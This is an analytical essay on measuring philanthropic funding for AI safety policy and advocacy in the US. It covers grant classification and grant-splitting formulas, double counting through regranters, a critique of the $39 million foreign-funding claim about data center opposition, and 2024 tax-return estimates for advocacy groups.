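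The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. When Politico reported on the program, three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

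Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But according to a 2022 document, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants didn't need to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot also said Horizon now operates independently of Open Philanthropy. He didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its current funding came from there.

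The tax test doesn't help much, because a fellow who drafts a bill does so as the senator's aide, not as Horizon's representative. Politico shows that the fellows had access, but doesn't identify a bill that one of them changed to suit the funder. Field-building is therefore the fairest label, though a tally should list fellowships inside government separately from ordinary training courses, because the fellowships also give a senator a free AI specialist.

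The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI. Under the tax rules, an article that endorses a bill isn't lobbying if it doesn't encourage readers to act. Field-building is again the better label, because a reporter who reports whatever they find isn't trying to change government policy. Their reporting can still change what voters and officials think, and a funder worried about AI may well hope that it does. Whichever label a tally uses, it should use it for every donor. If Coefficient's grant to Tarbell counts as policy money, so do Humanity AI's grants to the Pulitzer Center, which also supports journalism.

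### How many researchers are there for each advocate?

Green-Lowe estimated from organisations' websites and LinkedIn that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between three and four.

He sorted people mainly by job title. He counted anyone titled researcher, fellow or policy analyst as a researcher, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He classified managers by what their staff did, counting them as half of each where necessary, and divided support staff according to their organisation's mix of work. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and groups that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also left out people who seemed to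 want no coordination on AI.

He omitted the ten people at his own group because he thought it very likely that they would all need jobs in other fields soon. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also didn't count the 22 staff of Epoch AI as researchers, and including them would raise the ratio to 4.0. Outsiders can't easily check his other decisions because he didn't publish the list. He said some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, and offered to share the names case by case.

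Job titles also don't show when someone does both research and advocacy. Green-Lowe tested how much this matters by supposing that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. Under those assumptions, there were about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

In the comments, one reader pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the US vice president had read, and said the research behind it took most of the effort and was instrumental to its success. A reply called the main text an advocacy document, with the research on a secondary page. That answers the objection but exposes a weakness in the count, because everyone who wrote such a document could have the job title "researcher". Another reader thought few people could switch between research and advocacy because the skills are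 so different, but largely dropped the objection after learning that Green-Lowe meant governance research, not technical work. A third agreed with much of the argument but still thought research very important, because nobody yet knows well enough what to advocate.

Later users of the ratio have applied it too broadly. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* at one point gives 3.6 as the figure for "US AI safety", although Green-Lowe excluded technical safety staff. It also says that only about a fifth of some 500 people in non-technical AI safety work are advocates, apparently by applying his US ratio to the whole field. The ratio also doesn't measure how money is divided. Advocacy groups buy advertisements and hire outside lobbying firms in addition to employing staff, so advocacy's share of spending could be well above its 22% share of staff.

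### Three policy grants, or at least eight

A 2026 forum post, written to persuade donors to support 501(c)(4)s, counted grants instead. It found that only three of 158 grants that Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI fund had listed for 2025 were for policy work. They went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, which got money for a policy fellowship.

A commenter objected that Coefficient had made more policy grants than that, and named five others just among its grants above $1 million. The recipients were the Oxford AI governance initiative, the campaign group Global Shield, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the research centre GovAI, and Tarbell. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had not been "the most robust methodology", but said the main aim was to find grants to 501(c)(4)s. The search had missed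 even the Global Shield grant, which the commenter listed as for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy".

The correction raises the share of policy grants among the 158 from 2% to at least 5%. Both percentages are based on the number of grants, not their dollar value, and the commenter didn't claim to have found every policy grant. Coefficient has since added 2025 grants to its list.

### Why advocates count narrowly and critics count broadly

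People who want more money for advocacy have a reason to define it narrowly, because a small total makes the work look neglected. As a result, some of the lowest estimates of spending on AI safety advocacy come from its own advocates. Critics have a reason to use a broader definition, because a large total makes the donors look powerful.

The interests on each side are fairly open. Green-Lowe's series begins with an appeal for donations to his group, which most institutional AI safety donors had declined to fund. CeSIA's head admits to having "skin in this game". The forum post compared its three grants with the industry's lobbying budget to show donors how little money the safety side had. Politico's critics had the opposite worry, that one donor's network would crowd out concerns such as bias and privacy.

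Under Green-Lowe's rules, most of CSET's staff would count as researchers, which would support the claim that advocacy is severely short of people. Politico describes the same centre as part of a "sprawling web of AI influence". Both descriptions can be honest, because Green-Lowe wanted to know who was approaching Congress, while Politico wanted to know who paid the experts Congress already listened to.

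### A graded scheme

A tally can serve both purposes if it gives a separate subtotal for each kind of work.

| Grade | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Contact with officials or appeals to the public about specific legislation, as tax or disclosure law defines them | A registered lobbyist's salary |
| Other advocacy | Pressing governments to act in ways those laws don't cover | A public campaign about AI risk that names no bill |
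| Policy research | Studying what governments could or should do | A think-tank paper on licensing |
| Field-building | Training, placing and supporting people | Horizon fellowships |
| Technical research | Studying, testing or improving AI systems | Redwood's laboratory work |

The grade should depend on what the grantee does with the money. A grant shouldn't get a higher grade because of what its funder hoped for, or because an outsider quoted the study at a hearing. When the grantee takes a study to lawmakers and asks them to act, the cost of that work belongs in one of the top two grades. The cost of the research belongs there too only if the grantee wrote the study mainly for that campaign, which is roughly how the tax rules treat the $5,000 report. Many grants will fund work in several grades and need to be divided among them.

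Judging by their recipients and labels, one of the eight Coefficient grants was for other advocacy (Global Shield), five were for policy research (RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oxford, CNAS and GovAI) and two were for field-building (Training for Good and Tarbell). None was clearly for lobbying. The commenter was right that Coefficient made many more than three policy grants, and the post's author was right that very few of them paid for open advocacy.

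A total labelled "advocacy" should include only the top two grades. Someone who thinks think tanks matter more than lobbyists can reasonably add policy research, but should call the result "policy funding". On Green-Lowe's figures, adding the researchers to the advocates multiplies the number of staff by 4.6. Technical research, which made up nearly half of Coefficient's own total for 2025, is much harder to justify including.

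## How should a grant with several purposes be divided?

After grading the types of work, from lobbying down to technical research, a researcher still has to decide how much of each grant to count under each grade. Three recent grants from Coefficient Giving total $149.5 million if counted in full, but $5.7 million if the researcher counts one year of each and multiplies it by a guess at the share that pays for policy work.

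The smallest grant went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies AI standards, the governance of computing power and international governance. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the funder's entry, which lists $11,510,081 over two years as general support. Epoch AI's renewal is $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research's grant is more than $70 million over two. The think tank's grant dates from 2025 and the other two from 2026, but treating all three as made in the same year simplifies the arithmetic.

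### Four ways to split a grant

Some tallies count the whole grant whenever the recipient does any policy work. Under this rule, all three grants count in full, because even Redwood has a researcher who has written about political effort. This wrongly counts laboratory salaries as policy money. It can also lead to double counting across causes. A tally of money for AI forecasting could also include Epoch's whole $68 million, and a reader who added the two tallies would count it twice.

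Assigning each grant to its main purpose avoids that, since each dollar is counted under only one purpose. The think tank's grant counts in full and the other two count as zero, for a total of $5.8 million a year. But an organisation that spends 55% of its money on policy counts as entirely policy, while one that spends 45% doesn't count at all. These errors might roughly cancel over hundreds of grants, but they won't if many of the largest grantees are research groups with small policy teams, because the rule will miss the policy money in all of those grants.

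An equal split gives each purpose the same share, so the result depends on how many purposes somebody lists, even though the method looks neutral. If Redwood's purposes are "technical research" and "policy", half of its $35 million a year, or $17.5 million, counts as policy money. If the list has four kinds of technical research and one line for policy, the policy share falls to $7 million, although Redwood's work is the same. If policy is one of two purposes at both Redwood and Epoch, and the only purpose at the think tank, the policy money from the three grants totals $34.6 million a year.

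Splitting by the recipient's budget or staff time is the best of the four, because it uses evidence about what the organisation does. Charities report the expenses of their three largest programmes on Form 990. Those figures are a reasonable place to start, though a programme labelled "research" may include briefings for officials. Staff time is easier to estimate from outside, but like Green-Lowe's ratio it leaves out purchases, such as a laboratory's computing power.

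A grantee's past budget can also be a poor guide to how it will spend a new grant. According to Coefficient Giving, Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI, so it may divide the new money differently from last year's spending.

Budget shares also misattribute policy spending when some donors restrict their gifts. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year, including $2 million on policy. One donor gives $4 million that the group may spend only on testing AI models, and another gives $6 million of general support. Policy is 20% of the budget, but it uses none of the restricted grant and a third of the general one. Applying 20% to both grants produces the right total, $2 million, but credits $800,000 of it to a donor who paid for no policy work. This error hardly matters for a tally of the whole field, but it matters a good deal for a claim about one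 donor's influence.

### The formula

The calculation for a single year is:

counted amount = grant ÷ years × policy share, less any part already counted through a regranter

Dividing a multi-year grant by its number of years assumes equal instalments, which is usually the best an outsider can do. A funder may also date the same grant differently in different records. Pisces Foundation, an environmental and education funder, lists grants in its database by the calendar year it approved them and in its tax filing by the July-to-June year it paid them. A grant it approved in November 2025 and paid the following August would appear under 2025 in the database and in the filing for the year ending June 2027. A tally should take all of a funder's grants from the same record.

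The policy share of a grant depends on what the tally covers. The tally in the table below includes policy research as well as advocacy. The think tank's share is 60% because some of its work may be training or technical study, which the tally excludes. Epoch's is 10% because some of its work may be analysis of proposed rules. Redwood's is 0%, assuming all its work is technical. These shares are illustrative, and better information about the three groups would justify changing them.

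| Recipient | Grant | Years | Per year | Policy share (illustrative) | Counted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.51M | 2 | $5.76M | 60% | $3.45M |
| Epoch AI | $68M | 3 | $22.67M | 10% | $2.27M |
| Redwood Research | $70M | 2 | $35.00M | 0% | $0 |
| Total (before rounding) | $149.5M | | $63.4M | | $5.7M |

Dividing by years reduces the $149.5 million to $63.4 million and requires almost no judgment. The further reduction to $5.7 million comes entirely from the assumed shares.

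The total is very close to the $5.8 million from the main-purpose rule, but only because two errors in that rule happen to offset each other. Given these shares, it overcounts the think tank by $2.3 million and misses $2.3 million at Epoch.

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Think tank | Epoch | Redwood | Counted for one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy only, leaving out policy research | 20% | 0% | 0% | $1.2M |
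| Shares in the table above | 60% | 10% | 0% | $5.7M |
| All of the think tank's work is policy | 100% | 10% | 0% | $8.0M |
| Much of the research is for policymakers | 100% | 50% | 10% | $20.6M |

Epoch AI accounts for about three-fifths of the difference between $5.7 million and $20.6 million, so its share deserves the most checking. In *Funders*, Epoch answers "No" when asked whether it lobbies or advocates for specific policies, and adds that it makes no policy recommendations. That supports a share of 0% in a tally of advocacy. But Epoch also lists consulting work for the European Union's AI Office and the UK's science and technology department, and says it might publish, for example, an estimate of how many developers a rule based on computing power would affect. That is policy research in the ordinary sense, so 0% would be too low in a tally of policy funding.

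A small change in the share counted from a large grant can also affect the total more than a large change in the share counted from a small one. Counting 10% of Redwood's grant instead of none adds $3.5 million, slightly more than the entire amount counted for the think tank. Researchers tend to focus on groups with "policy" in the name, which may be the wrong focus when estimating a total.

### One grant, two sets of figures

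A recipient may list a multi-year grant one instalment at a time. Epoch's page has no $68 million entry. Its newest entry from Coefficient is $22,732,096 of general support, dated October 2026. That is about $65,000 more than a third of $68 million, so it is almost certainly the first of three yearly instalments.

The earlier entries support this reading. Coefficient described the renewal as more than double its support over the previous four years. On Epoch's page, Coefficient's gifts from June 2022 to July 2026 add up to $25.1 million. The renewal is 2.7 times that total, while the October entry alone would be less than $25.1 million.

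A tally can use either the full commitment or the yearly instalments if it treats every grant the same way. Double counting can occur when someone merges the funder's list with the recipient's and checks for duplicates by amount. If one list records a full commitment of $68 million and the other records a yearly instalment of $22.7 million, the amounts don't match, so both entries stay in and the grant is counted as $90.7 million.

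Two smaller entries from Coefficient in 2026 have stated purposes: $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 in July for computing. If they are separate from the renewal, Epoch's total from Coefficient for the year is $26.1 million, 15% more than the October instalment alone. They are also easier to classify than general support. The tracker, for example, is a data project regardless of how Epoch spends the rest of its budget.

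### Subtracting what a regranter passed on

The last term of the formula applies only when a tally lists both a funder and a regranter it supports. Like the original grant, the amount subtracted should cover only one year and only policy work. Suppose a funder gives a regranter $3 million over three years, and half the regranter's grants are for policy. The counted amount for one year is $500,000. If the regranter passes on $600,000 of the money that year, half of it to policy groups already in the tally, the right deduction is $300,000, which leaves $200,000. Subtracting the full $600,000 would leave minus $100,000.

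Most regranters pool money from several donors, so calculating the deduction also requires an estimate of how much came from each. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. If the fund had made $1 million of policy grants that year, the natural deduction from Open Philanthropy's total would have been $400,000. This assumes that the donors' money mixed evenly and that the fund spent it in the year it arrived. No deduction is needed if the tally leaves out the regranter's own list of grants. The same reasoning applies to transfers between affiliates, such as those that may have occurred within the Future of Life Institute's network.

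Matching names will not find every duplicate. Epoch's page lists $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner for a new test of AI models, "awarded via Manifund". That gift could appear under his name in one list, under Manifund's in another and as Epoch's income in a third. The page also lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn that came through a donor-advised fund, so his name won't appear on the tax return that records it.

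Climate philanthropy has a much larger example. In the Montana Department of Justice's *Letter to DOJ re* (2026), state officials asked the federal government to investigate American groups that take money from five European foundations. The largest recipient, the ClimateWorks Foundation in San Francisco, received nearly $344 million over a decade. ClimateWorks has itself made over 2,800 grants worth more than $2 billion since 2008. Its grantees include the New Venture Fund and the Windward Fund, which also received tens of millions of dollars directly from the same European foundations.

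Adding up everything those American groups received would therefore count some dollars twice. Regranting also makes it harder to tell how the money is finally used. ClimateWorks funds groups around the world, so a dollar that enters the United States through it may pay for work in another country.

### When a rough rule is good enough

Rough rules can work when few organisations fit more than one category. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations totalled about $34 million across 89 organisations. An outside analyst looked briefly at each organisation's website and assigned it one or two causes. For each cause, the analyst calculated a minimum by counting only the money for organisations that clearly worked mainly in that area. The maximum added the full amount for every organisation that had the cause as one of its two. The best guess was the midpoint, which is equivalent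 to dividing each two-cause organisation's money equally between its causes.

AI received $29.4 million, or 86%, by that method, and biosecurity came next with $2.6 million. AI's total could be as low as $28.2 million (82%) or as high as $30.6 million (89%). An equal split is crude for an organisation that does only a little AI work, but it has little effect on this estimate because only about $2.5 million went to organisations for which AI was one of two causes.

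The 86% covers technical research and policy together. The same rule would do much worse at separating them, because one large organisation that does both is enough to make it nearly useless. In the Coefficient example, the rule would label the think tank as policy, Redwood as technical research, and Epoch as both. The estimate for policy would then range from $5.8 million to $28.4 million a year. The midpoint, $17.1 million, is three times the figure from the illustrative shares.

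The analyst also considered only what each organisation had done in the past two years, since many of the fund's grantees had recently moved into AI. That is sensible for grants made in 2025, but it would be a serious mistake for gifts made in 2016, because it would classify them by the recipient's current work.

### The $39 million of foreign gifts

The American Energy Institute made this mistake in its April 2026 report, *Foreign-Funded Opposition to U.S. Data Center Expansion*, which has become a common source for the claim that foreigners are paying for resistance to AI infrastructure. Jean (2026), in *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S*, describes the institute as a nonprofit that promotes American energy through fossil fuels and notes that her newspaper had not verified its conclusions.

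The report's main finding, as The Center Square quotes it, is that 12 organisations "actively opposing U.S. data center development" had together received more than $39 million from foreign donors. The institute took the figure from tax filings, annual reports and grant databases. The finding could be true even if none of the money paid for work on data centers.

News coverage then broadened the claim. The Center Square's opening line described the $39 million as going to "the anti-AI data center movement", and The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* did the same. The institute encouraged this reading by concluding in its report, in the passage Jean quotes, that foreign donors are financing a coordinated campaign.

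The individual gifts are in Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, which uses the same data:

| Donor | Gifts up to March 2026 | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | $18.4M | 350.org, GAIA, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change |
| Hansjörg Wyss | $14.0M | Indivisible, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA |
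| KR Foundation | About $3.5M | Oil Change International, 350.org, Friends of the Earth |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | About $3.2M | John Muir Project, 350.org |
| Chris Hohn | $0.2M | Extinction Rebellion |

These amounts add up to about $39.3 million, which matches the institute's total. The article calls Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, the chief donor, but its own figures show that the Oak Foundation gave over $4 million more. All 11 groups in the table signed a December 2025 letter to Congress calling for a national moratorium on new data centers. They make up about 5% of the letter's more than 230 signatories and account for all of the foreign money in the total.

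The institute applied the whole-grant rule without dividing by years. Masley (2026) writes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that the $39 million is the donors' total giving to these groups, most of it over ten years or longer. For much of that time there was no data center boom to oppose. Masley thinks climate groups are wrong to fight data centers, so he has no obvious reason to defend them against the charge.

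The purposes that are public also suggest that the grants were not for work on data centers. The data came from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog group. Its summary, *Over $2.65 Billion in Foreign Money Influencing U.S. Politics* (2026), quotes the stated purposes of several grants, including electric vehicles, fossil fuel advertising and cities without private cars, and none mentions data centers. The Danish KR Foundation earmarked over $300,000 of its money for 350.org for campaigns urging investors to sell their fossil fuel shares. A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation told the Free Beacon that the foundation had no involvement in the letter and that its grants to the signatories were "unrelated". The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the dates make its claim about the grants believable for most of the money.

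Nobody has published the share that paid for work on data centers, but the formula gives rough limits. If the donors gave evenly over ten years, one year's gifts come to $3.9 million. Two full years, which would include local fights before the letter, come to $7.9 million. Even if the groups worked only on data centers during those two years, that is a fifth of the headline figure.

The recipients plainly worked on more than data centers. If data centers took up 10% of their work, the counted amount is about $800,000, or 2% of the $39 million. At 25%, it is about $2 million, or 5%. The 10% and 25% figures are guesses, like the shares used for the Coefficient grants. The counted amount would be higher if the donors gave more in recent years, and lower if they restricted many of the gifts to other work.

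The share to count is very unlikely to be zero. Jason Isaac, the institute's chief executive, argues for counting the full figure in the Washington Examiner article *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026). He describes local Sierra Club chapters coaching residents of six states to block zoning changes, and protests in Indianapolis that the Sierra Club and Indivisible helped to organise. Some general support probably paid for staff who did this work.

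Money is fungible to some extent, so a gift for climate campaigns can free other money for fighting data centers. But it can equally free money for everything else these groups do. Counting the gift in full for that reason would mean counting the same $2.1 million to the Sierra Club three times, as money against coal plants, for national parks and against data centers. A tally that accounts for fungibility would need an estimate of how much more a group spent on data centers because of the gift.

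Even the money a group spends on data centers may not all fund opposition to them. *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (Governors' Wind Energy Coalition, 2026), a reposted Politico article, reports that the Sierra Club has taken part in private talks with Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia. The Rockefeller Foundation supports the talks, which aim for a national agreement on the terms under which companies may build. More than 100 environmental and progressive groups have objected to the talks. Anyone tallying money "against AI infrastructure" would have to decide how to count a group that signs a letter demanding a moratorium and then helps negotiate the conditions for construction.

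A month after the institute's report, the whole-grant rule produced a far larger number. Bitcoin Policy Institute wrote that foreign-tied charities had put "more than $2 billion" into American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now flowed directly to the organisations driving the campaign against data centers. The $2 billion figure comes from Americans for Public Trust, whose revised total is $2.65 billion. The $39.3 million is 1.5% of that revised total, before any deduction for years or other work.

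## How much reaches the groups that press for AI laws?

The main US groups that openly press for AI laws spent between about $2.4 million and $13.5 million in 2024. The low figure includes only spending that was clearly for lobbying or other advocacy, while the high figure includes the groups' whole budgets, with research and office costs. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety in the same year. The estimate of the groups' spending is for 2024 because most of it is based on tax returns from that year. Returns for 2025 were due by mid-November 2026, so better figures should follow soon.

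### What the tax returns show

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4), gives an unusually clear breakdown of its spending. According to Siviq, it spent $2.59 million in 2024, with $1.36 million going to advocacy and lobbying, $542,000 to policy research, about $180,000 to communications and coalition work, and $508,000 to management and fundraising. Outside lobbying firms received $467,500 of the total.

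ARI's charitable arm, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3) that had no employees and reported no lobbying. According to Siviq, it took in $4.63 million in 2024, its first year, and spent $954,000. Nearly all of that spending was a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, a much larger think tank. The arm's tax return describes its work as nonpartisan education for policymakers, which is closer to field-building than to advocacy. Adding the two arms' spending together gives an "ARI budget" of $3.5 million, but more than a quarter of that went to the Aspen Institute.

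The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Siviq puts the fund's spending that year at $2.39 million, including $501,000 for lobbyists and $477,000 for lawyers. Pay and benefits for its four employees came to less than a quarter of its spending, so Green-Lowe's count of advocates would greatly understate the size of a group like this. Its tax return reports all its programme work as one item covering lobbying, safety and policy research, and events.

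The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a charity outside the AI safety network, promotes fairness and accountability in AI. Its president, Merve Hickok, has complained that the money going to opposing AI camps has polarised the field. The center spent $552,000 in 2024, according to Siviq, about a fifth of what ARI's 501(c)(4) spent.

| Group | Tax status | Revenue, 2024 | Spending, 2024 | Policy work only? |
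|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 501(c)(4) | $5.24M | $2.59M | Yes, including policy research |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(3) | $4.63M | $0.95M | No, mostly a grant for education |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | $3.58M | $2.39M | No, includes some safety research |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | 501(c)(3) | $0.92M | $0.55M | Not clear from the return |

Revenue would be a poor substitute for spending here. The first three groups in the table together reported $13.5 million of revenue but spent $5.9 million. Donors had pledged but not yet paid $4.6 million of that revenue by the end of the year. A tally of "money received by AI advocacy groups in 2024" could therefore count these three groups at $13.5 million, $8.9 million or $5.9 million.

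### Groups with no usable tax figures

Michael Dickens, who donates to AI safety groups and writes about his choices, considered four 501(c)(4)s in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025): ARI, ControlAI, Encode and the AI Policy Network. The table above includes ARI but leaves out the other three. Dickens didn't expect ARI to struggle for funding, which fits its tax return, though he found it "pretty opaque" about its work.

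Encode campaigns on AI in Congress and the states, and co-sponsored SB 1047. It also takes credit for a provision in the 2025 defence act requiring the president's positive action to launch a nuclear weapon. A report filed in July 2025 shows $50,000 of lobbying, apparently for one quarter (U.S. Senate, 2025). At that rate Encode's lobbying would cost $200,000 a year, but its full budget would also cover state campaigns, local chapters and staff who don't lobby.

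The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress for AI safety laws. Eevee (2025) asked in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* which groups most needed money, and one reply said the network probably had funding for most of 2026. This suggests donors had not abandoned 501(c)(4)s, but the reply gives no amount. The Secure AI Project, which works on state bills, hardly affects a count for 2024. Siviq's *Secure AI Project* lists it among nonprofits under $500,000 and gives its net margin as 100%, which means it had spent almost nothing.

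Some 501(c)(3)s also press for laws while doing a lot of other work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety group, wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) lists "communicating policy solutions" as part of its work in 2024. Dickens reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching up to $1.3 million of gifts to MIRI in 2025, so leaving MIRI out of the count may matter. PauseAI US has a full-time lobbyist and organises letters to Congress. The count also leaves out the Center for AI Safety itself, the 501(c)(3) behind the Action Fund, because much of its work is technical research and field-building.

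The Future of Life Institute is probably the largest group for which this estimate relies on an older figure. Its 2023 accounts show $5.4 million in spending on all its programmes. That includes some work outside the United States or unrelated to legislation, but excludes any spending by a separate 501(c)(4) arm. The figure is a reasonable upper estimate for the institute's US policy work in 2023, but a weaker one for 2024.

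### What a small advocacy budget bought

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that asked Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI models and to create a government office that could block their release. Its director, Green-Lowe, published its finances in a May 2025 appeal for donations. Keeping its ten staff would cost at least $1.6 million a year, and it had about $150,000 left, enough for a little over a month. Salaries and health insurance took up more than 90% of the budget, and events about 3%.

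Green-Lowe lists what the group had done in just under two years with an average of about six full-time staff:

- 406 meetings with congressional offices
- 20 events and 14 research papers
- 46 appearances in news coverage
- model legislation, published in 2024 and revised in 2025

The total cost was probably a little under $2 million. Impala, a nonprofit database, lists a budget of $301,000 for the group in "2024", but it also labels ARI's 2023 figures "2024", so this is probably the budget for the group's short first year. Six staff at the later average of $160,000 each would have cost $960,000 in 2024, and five months at the 2025 rate adds about $670,000. Even if the entire cost is assigned to the meetings, it comes to less than $5,000 per meeting.

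It is much harder to establish whether the meetings changed anything. Green-Lowe reports that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills, but he doesn't name the offices, and none of the bills passed. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It was the only listed endorser of a bill that would have spent $5 million on screening customers who order synthetic DNA. This is decent evidence that a small budget can get an unknown group meetings, but not that the money produced a law, which Green-Lowe expected to take years or a disaster.

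Although the group existed to persuade Congress, its lobbying reports covered only about a fifth of its costs. It reported $77,591 of lobbying for the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, when its budget was running at about $400,000 a quarter. The rest of its costs fell outside the legal definition of lobbying.

### Why funders declined

In 2024 several donors made six-figure donations to the group after a half-hour video call. The next year, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and others turned it down. Green-Lowe says none of them offered a specific criticism of its work. Some preferred other opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group wasn't a good use of money.

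His account is one-sided, because he was asking for donations at the time, but it includes some reasons for a funder to hesitate. Much of the original volunteer team left soon after the first professional hires, and the group didn't reach its full size until January 2025. It had also hired assuming that money would stay as easy to raise as it was in 2024.

A general dislike of advocacy can't be the whole explanation, because funders were evidently willing to pay for some lobbying. Eevee quotes a list of groups' finances that describes large Open Philanthropy grants to both of ARI's arms. Funders may have preferred ARI's broader and less confrontational approach, or thought ARI was better run.

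Two commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other motives. One, who works in government relations, thought press coverage tying advocacy groups to their donors, such as Politico's, had made federal policy work riskier to fund. If so, that coverage has reduced the amount going to open advocates. The other suspected, but wasn't confident, that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. This commenter noted a counterexample: Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported the Center for AI Policy.

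The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025. It estimates that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month and that it would need at least six months of funding in hand, or $900,000. That is about 0.3% of the $351 million that Coefficient committed to AI work that year.

### Paid videos and other public communication

AI safety groups have also begun to pay for messages to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that expanded to the United States in 2025, sponsors popular YouTube creators. One paid video got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 together got just over 8,000 views.

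Federal lobbying reports leave out appeals to the public, and the tax rules usually wouldn't count these videos as lobbying either, because a video warning that AI could kill everyone names no bill. Its sponsor may well hope that viewers will demand a law.

Tax returns should include payments to creators, but these may be hard to recognise because a group could enter them as advertising, professional fees or grants. Returns name individual contractors only if they were paid more than $100,000. In 2024 ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund together reported $6,361 of advertising. ARI also paid outside communications contractors $96,000, so counting only advertising would have left out most of ARI's spending on public communication.

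The Future of Life Institute's digital media programme gives a clearer idea of the scale. The institute launched it in 2025, had funded 30 projects by the spring of 2026, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, nearly as much as ARI spent on its advocacy and lobbying programme in 2024. But not all of it is advocacy as defined here. Some videos that AI safety groups support explain how quickly the technology is improving, or show AI systems behaving oddly, with no call for government action. Presenters of sponsored videos may also disagree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, told the newspaper he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people.

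The count below doesn't include ControlAI's total budget. This omission matters less for 2024 than it will for later years, because the sponsored videos were from 2025 or later.

### A low and a high total for 2024

The low column includes only money clearly assigned to advocacy in the records. The high column includes full budgets, with figures from other years filling two gaps.

| Group | Low | High | Figures used |
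|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | $1.54M | $2.59M | Advocacy and communications; all spending |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $0 | $0.95M | All spending, mostly the Aspen grant |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $0.50M | $2.39M | Lobbyists' fees; all spending |
| Center for AI Policy | $0.41M | $1.60M | Reported lobbying; its 2025 budget |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | $0 | $0.55M | All spending |
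| Future of Life Institute | $0 | $5.44M | All programme spending in 2023 |
| Total | $2.4M | $13.5M | |

The low total is too low for the sector because it leaves out the Action Fund's own staff and all of the Future of Life Institute's campaigns. The high total is probably too high for the groups it lists, since it counts the Center for AI Policy at a size it reached only in 2025 and attributes 40% of the spending to the Future of Life Institute. A simpler measure is the total spending of the three 501(c)(4)s in the table, which is about $6 million with the Center for AI Policy at $960,000.

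Neither total includes ControlAI, Encode, the AI Policy Network, PauseAI US, MIRI or the Center for AI Safety's main charity. They also exclude the unions, civil rights groups and consumer organisations that lobby on AI.

Green-Lowe's count of 55.75 full-time advocates, which excludes his own group, allows a separate, very rough check for 2025. These advocates would cost $8.9 million a year at the Center for AI Policy's $160,000 per employee, or $18 million at ARI's 2024 total spending of $324,000 per employee, which includes outside lobbyists. At the Action Fund's roughly $600,000 per employee, the total would be $33 million, though few groups rely as heavily on outside firms as it does.

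### Why funders' totals are so much larger

The omissions can't explain most of the gap. It would take about 60 more groups the size of ARI to raise the high total of $13.5 million to Coefficient's $168 million for 2024. The staff-based range for 2025 is also small, at 2% to 6% of the $566 million in Manifund's bulletin for that year.

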